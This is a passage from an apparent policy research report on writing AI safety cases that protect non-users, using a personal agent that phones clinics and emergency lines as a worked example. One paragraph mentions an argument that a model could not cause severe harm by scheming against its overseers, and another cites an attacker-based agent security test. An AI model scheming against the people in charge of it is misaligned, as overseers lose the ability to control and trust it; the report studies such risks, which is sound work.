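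Fast shutdown is most useful against harm that spreads. In Vaid's networks, the share of cheats nearly tripled between the first round after the planted cheat and the fourth, so stopping the agents after one round would have prevented most of the harm. But stopping an agent can also hurt people. When the test software retired agents in the clinic experiment, patients had nobody to answer their calls. A safety case that relies on shutdown has to specify who takes over the unfinished work.

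Identification is the easiest measure to introduce, and the others depend on it. A service can't count a company's calls, warn the company or cut it off without knowing whose agents are calling. Hammond and colleagues include infrastructure for agents in their governance proposals, and a signed label on each call or message would be a modest start. Honest companies would adopt labels first, so a service would also need a stricter limit for unlabelled traffic.

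Action limits should therefore be the main day-to-day control, but they cannot replace outcome limits, because the only way to tell whether an action limit was set correctly is to measure the outcome.

### A verdict on each method

| Method | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Following each action to the people it reaches | Usable now | It needs no frequencies, and other people's agents can go on the list as receivers |
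| Four-question test for including a harm | Usable with changes | The question about cause should ask whether the system contributes to the harm, not whether it causes it alone |
| Limit on individual risk | Usable with changes | Risks add up safely even when failures are linked, but the rates must come from group tests |
| Expected deaths | Usable with changes | As for individual risk |
| F-N curve | Usable with changes | It needs extra points for failures that spread, and a range at every point |
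| Criterion line as a pass mark | Unusable | The error is larger than most margins, though a system far above the line has still failed |
| Dutch formula for dividing a limit | Unusable for now | Nobody has measured how closely different companies' agents fail together |
| Cumulative impact assessment | Usable now | The service can measure its own condition without knowing whose agents caused it |
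| Stress scenario | Usable now | It needs no probability and can assume that every agent fails at once |
| Limits on actions | Usable now | An engineer can test them, if somebody derives the cap from an outcome |

Whether the Dutch formula holds for agents depends on one unknown, the correlation between different companies' failures. With 20 companies, that correlation can change each company's limit up to 20-fold. Experiments could narrow that range, but they would need agents from different companies, and the networks in Vaid's study all used one model. Until such experiments are done, a developer that divides a limit should assume the worst correlation it cannot rule out.

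Most of the "usable with changes" verdicts depend on testing agents in groups, which takes a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 of their scenarios, with a separate Opus 5 agent for each user, takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A developer can use group tests to find common failures and measure how much worse agents behave together than alone. For rare failures, the developer has to rely on hard limits and stress scenarios, because no practical number of runs would be enough to estimate the frequencies that an F-N curve needs.

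## Writing third-party claims into the case and keeping them true

Hard limits and stress scenarios protect people only once a developer writes them into the safety case as claims a reviewer can check. The developer also has to keep those claims true after release, when people who have never heard of the company hold most of the evidence about harm.

### A claim tree for the personal agent

Suppose the company behind the personal agent buys its model from another developer and has added two controls. A separate program, the call limiter, lets no more than 20 of the company's agents phone the emergency line in any hour. Other software makes the agent confirm a patient's date of birth before it changes an appointment. The claims might read as follows, with invented figures as before.

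The top claim is that this version of the agent, with its current permissions and controls, is safe enough for the next three months, both for its users and for people who do not use it. These non-users include callers to emergency and medical advice lines anywhere in the country, patients at the clinics it phones, people its messages describe, and volunteers who receive those messages.

- **The list of people is complete enough.** The company has traced every action the agent can take to the people it reaches.
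  - *Evidence:* the table of actions and routes to harm, interviews with the ambulance service and several clinics, a search of public incident records, and outsiders' objections with the company's replies.
- **No non-user bears too much risk.** The most exposed patient's risk of death is below 1 in 100,000 a year, and nobody has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing an appointment.
  - *Evidence:* the ambulance service's data on its most frequent callers, tests of agents in groups, and 300 planted booking errors, all of which the date-of-birth check caught.
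- **No single fault can flood the emergency line.** If every copy tries to phone within the same ten minutes, only 20 calls get through.
  - *Evidence:* a full-scale test of the limiter on a simulated phone line, an independent review of its code, and an estimate of how often it fails.
- **Public services can bear the total load.** The emergency line can handle the calls of all known and planned agents, and this company's agents postpone non-urgent calls to the advice line whenever the average call takes more than five minutes.
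  - *Evidence:* the services' own figures for capacity and waiting times, the assumed number of other operators, and a test of the postponement rule.

The limiter makes the claim about individual risk much easier to defend. Without it, the most exposed patients face a risk of 7.5 in a million a year, which is too close to the ceiling given how rough the estimates are. If the limiter works, false emergency reports are the only remaining cause of death in the earlier example. They cause 0.005 deaths a year, and if half of those fall on the same 1,000 patients, each has a risk of 2.5 in a million a year, a quarter of the ceiling. The date-of-birth check similarly reduces the risk of losing an appointment. For the man who shared a name with a frequent patient, that risk was 1 in 20 each year, and a check that misses one error in 100 cuts it to 1 in 2,000.

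The claim about total load needs its own evidence, because a limiter controls only one company's agents. If 20 companies each allowed 20 calls an hour, the emergency line could receive 400 extra calls an hour. At four minutes each, those calls would keep about 27 call handlers busy, and only the ambulance service knows whether it could spare them.

The limiter also creates a danger for users. The twenty-first call in an hour might be about a real heart attack, so the company needs staff who check blocked calls at once and pass on the genuine ones. The case should state that the company has accepted some risk to its customers to protect other people.

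Public incident records are useful evidence for the list of people. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them nobody had attacked the system, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a security test for agents, begin with an attacker, so a good score on it would be little evidence that an honest user's agent won't cancel the wrong scan. We cannot calculate failure rates from the registry, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

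The case also needs a list of the harms that fail the inclusion test or belong in somebody else's case, with a name beside each.

| Excluded harm | Reason | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes at clinics whose own software requires a date of birth | The software's supplier has agreed in writing to enforce the check | The supplier |
| Attackers take over the agent | Their plans are hard to express as frequencies | The company, in a separate security case |
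| The model helps someone build a weapon | This depends on the underlying model's abilities | The model's developer |
| Users' former plumbers lose work | Ordinary competition | Nobody |
| The public slowly loses trust in the emergency line | No traceable cause | Nobody yet, and the company has told the regulator |

### PRAISE, BIG and the system-in-context

The tree limits the risk to non-users but doesn't show that it is fair for them to bear it. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for that argument, called PRAISE. The developer fills in three tables recording each group's benefits, remaining risks and any limits on its freedom to make its own choices, then looks for unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive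 a larger benefit or some other compensation. If the developer cannot remove an unacceptable combination, the working assumption is that it should not deploy the system.

A patient who cannot afford the personal agent and depends on ambulances bears only risk, so the agent fails this test. The company could pay for extra call handlers, which would shorten the wait for everyone, and it would not need to know in advance whom its agents will harm. It could also try to pass with a token benefit, such as free weather alerts, which is a good reason to ask the patients what they think of the offer. The standard under PRAISE is high, since a system is acceptable only if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. But Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure benefits and how much psychological or economic harm is tolerable, so a developer still needs numerical limits.

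*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places the PRAISE ethical argument above an argument about the whole system, which in turn sits above an argument about the AI model inside it. A reviewer can trace a harm down through these layers to the test meant to prevent it. One example is a satellite that detects wildfires. A false alarm can send fire crews to the wrong place while people near a real fire wait, so the engineers require the system to raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month.

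An engineer can test this claim about third parties, but it has the same weakness as a marginal-risk baseline. If the satellite operates alongside the current service instead of replacing it, crews could receive 104 false alarms a month even though each service meets the requirement.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary more carefully, using a "system-in-context" that lists what the company assures, what it relies on without assuring, and what is out of scope. It also records how the system may change while the claim lasts. In the paper's example, a fictional company called RobotCorp uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured, including its permissions and the checks on its code. The Gemini model,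 as Google supplies it, is part of the environment, which RobotCorp relies on but does not assure.

The list of things the company relies on needs the closest review for effects on third parties. The personal agent's list would include the ambulance service, the clinics' booking software and other companies' agents. If the company just assumes that the ambulance service will answer quickly, its safety case leaves out the burden that its own calls place on the service. Each entry therefore needs a written assumption, someone to check it, and a decision about what happens if it proves false.

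The safety case needs an equally careful definition of which people it covers. RobotCorp's stated requirements on physical harm cover its own employees and its customers' employees, but a delivery driver who walks through a customer's factory may be neither.

### Dividing the claims between developer and deployer

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish upstream safety, which concerns a general-purpose model, from downstream safety, which concerns a product in a particular setting. The personal agent needs both, and the claims could divide like this:

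| Subject | The model's developer | The company that sells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Describes how the model fails and how often | Works out what each failure would do to a clinic or a phone line |
| Controls | States which controls its claims assume | Builds and tests those controls |
| Shared flaws | Estimates what one flaw would do across all its customers' products | Estimates what it would do across its own products |
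| Changes | Gives notice before it changes the model | Repeats its tests before it uses the new version |

Railway suppliers call the assumptions in such a bargain "safety application conditions", and Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to adopt them. For example, the developer might claim that its model wrongly tries to phone the emergency line in no more than one task in ten million, provided the customer's software asks the user to confirm each call. A million agents that each perform 1,000 tasks a year would then make at most about 100 such attempts in that time. If the customer removed the confirmation step, the claim would no longer apply.

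McDermid and colleagues warn that a component is difficult to analyse without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in some mix of the two. Covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a motor, so a developer should make a few narrow claims with clear conditions instead of one broad claim that the model is safe.

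Barrett and colleagues report that developers of frontier AI do not provide safety cases that customers can build on. The closest they found was Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it. That argument covered only use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

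If the developer provides no safety case, the company that sells the agent should assume the model may misbehave and rely on controls it can test itself, such as the call limiter. Shared flaws are harder to deal with because the company does not know who else uses the model or for what. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice commits developers to recognising the importance of cooperating with companies that build on their models, but it says only that such cooperation "may involve" agreements to share information. The chapter also applies to models rather than to finished systems.

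Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases into parts, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. Dividing the claims among several parties can still work if one party is responsible for the whole case. That should be the company that sells the agent, because it decides whom the agent may contact.

### Reports from people who do not use the system

A patient who loses a scan has no account with the company and may not know that an agent phoned the clinic. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four of them, run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accept reports only about the company's own products, so a receptionist who cannot tell whose agent phoned does not know which to use. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, and one form has 53 fields. Developers also want to know the model, version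 and product, which a bystander usually cannot tell them.

Longpre and colleagues designed a shorter form, with six required fields, that lets people send one report to several companies and registries. They tested their ideas on 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly developers, researchers and security bodies, with no one from a hospital or an ambulance service.

California accepts reports from the public through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but few harms to bystanders would qualify. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the incident must involve either a catastrophic risk or death or bodily injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires a report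 to explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it was associated with the internal use of a model, and few patients could do either.

In the EU, companies that have signed the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to someone's health within 15, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). These periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they may never start if non-users have no way to tell the company.

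*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites a risk management profile for AI agents that calls for automatic notices of malfunctions and near misses to "relevant AI actors". That term probably doesn't cover a third party such as a clinic whose appointments an agent has changed.

The personal agent's company could do better cheaply. It could include a short reference code in the label on each call and message, and anyone could report a problem by phone or email, giving that code or just the time of the call. The company would look up the technical details itself and tell the person what it had done about the problem.

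Complaints would still miss many errors. Suppose the agent changes 50 wrong appointments a year and one patient in ten complains, so the company receives about five complaints. If the error rate doubled, the company would expect ten complaints, but nearly half the time it would receive fewer by chance. Checking a random sample of calls against the clinics' records would be much more reliable. The ambulance service could likewise count dangerous delays and calls from labelled agents.

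### When to reopen the case

The EU's Code requires developers to choose trigger points for new tests during a model's life. Its examples include the passage of time, the computing power used in training, and changes in who can use the model. Most of these concern the developer's own actions, but a claim about a public service can become false while the agent stays exactly the same. The personal agent's company should reopen its case when any of the following happens:

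- The model, its permissions or its controls change.
- More companies sell similar agents than the case assumed.
- A service loses staff, or its waiting time crosses the agreed level.
- Somebody reports a harm, or a group of people, that is not on the list.
- The three months run out.

A trigger needs a consequence, or the company may note it and carry on. In Barrett and colleagues' example, a move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6 means the agent may not add code to RobotCorp's products until the company has repeated its checks. Similarly, the personal agent could lose permission to phone the emergency line, and the company's staff would handle its urgent calls in the meantime.

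Some harms, such as a tumour that grows after a missed scan, take much longer than three months to appear. In England, an injured person generally has three years to sue from the date they learn of the injury. The company therefore has to keep its call records for years rather than three months.

### Liability and insurance

An injured customer can rely on a contract, but an injured stranger usually has to sue for negligence, which means proving that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Someone whose relative died waiting for an ambulance would struggle to show that one agent's call caused the death. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive helps, because it treats software as a product and removes the need to prove carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a volunteer's wasted time.

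The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak incentive when deaths are rare. Before the company added its limiter, the personal agent caused an expected 0.015 deaths a year. If a court awarded £2 million per death, the expected cost would be £30,000 a year, or three pence per user. The 200 deaths in the national outage would cost £400 million, which might bankrupt the company before it had paid the families.

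Insurance can solve the bankruptcy problem if the policy is large enough and pays the people who are hurt. For an agent that makes phone calls, *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) recommends choosing a well-insured service when the risk is fairly high. It treats insurance as a way for the user to transfer risk, and it suggests judging that risk by privacy, confidentiality and whether anyone can audit the agent, but does not list harm to the person who answers the phone.

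Motor insurance is a better model. British drivers must carry insurance that pays the people they injure, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay a website owner who cannot find out whose agents vandalised the site. A safety case should state how much cover the company has and whether a stranger can claim on it. The company should not treat that cover as a reason to accept more risk, because compensation comes after the injury.

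### Who can speak for third parties

Porter and colleagues want affected groups or their "trusted representatives" to take part in the review, and they warn against letting the people with the most money dominate it. The EU's Code mentions "expert or lay representatives of civil society". For the personal agent, the ambulance service could speak about delays, a patients' group about missed appointments, and a volunteers' association about unwanted messages. Each has its own interests, and an ambulance service, for instance, might accept longer waits in return for a large payment from the company. Nobody represents people who share a name with an agent's user, so a regulator or an ombudsman would have to speak for them.

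Outsiders have influenced safety rules before. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable individual and societal risk, according to the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. Two years later, in 1988, HSE published the report that its limits for workers and the public come from.

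Some researchers would go further and have a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which the regulator would read alongside the safety case. Clymer and colleagues proposed this for frontier AI, and McDermid and colleagues think it might have considerable merit because so much about advanced AI is uncertain. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

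A simpler rule could give third parties much of the benefit. Under it, their representatives would see the evidence, receive money for expert advice and submit written objections, and the company would have to answer each objection in the safety case. They should not have a veto, because one small group could then block a product that saves many lives. The regulator would decide, with the objection and the answer on the record.

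### Signs of a badly drawn boundary

HSE has long collected the mistakes that companies make in this kind of work, and HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* illustrates them with 26 case studies. A reviewer of an AI safety case could start with these checks:

| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The definition of harm leaves people out | Pick one injured non-user and look for a claim that covers them. If there is none, look for them among the exclusions. |
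| The limit applies only to each deployment | Multiply it by the number of deployments, then by the number of companies. |
| An average hides an exposed group | Ask for the risk to the most exposed people and their share of the total harm. |
| A public service absorbs the burden | Look for the service's own statement of what it can handle, and find out who pays. |
| The baseline includes other companies' agents | Ask how the service performed before any agents used it. |
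| The claim expires before the harm appears | Compare the claim period with the slowest harm on the list, and check how long the company keeps records. |
| Only customers can report problems | Try to report one without an account. |

The check on averages takes the most work, because a company may have no figures for separate groups. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a way to use records of past incidents to measure how much each kind of harm is concentrated on particular groups.

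The first check alone would have exposed the gap in the original clinic example, because no claim in that safety case covered the patient who lost her scan.
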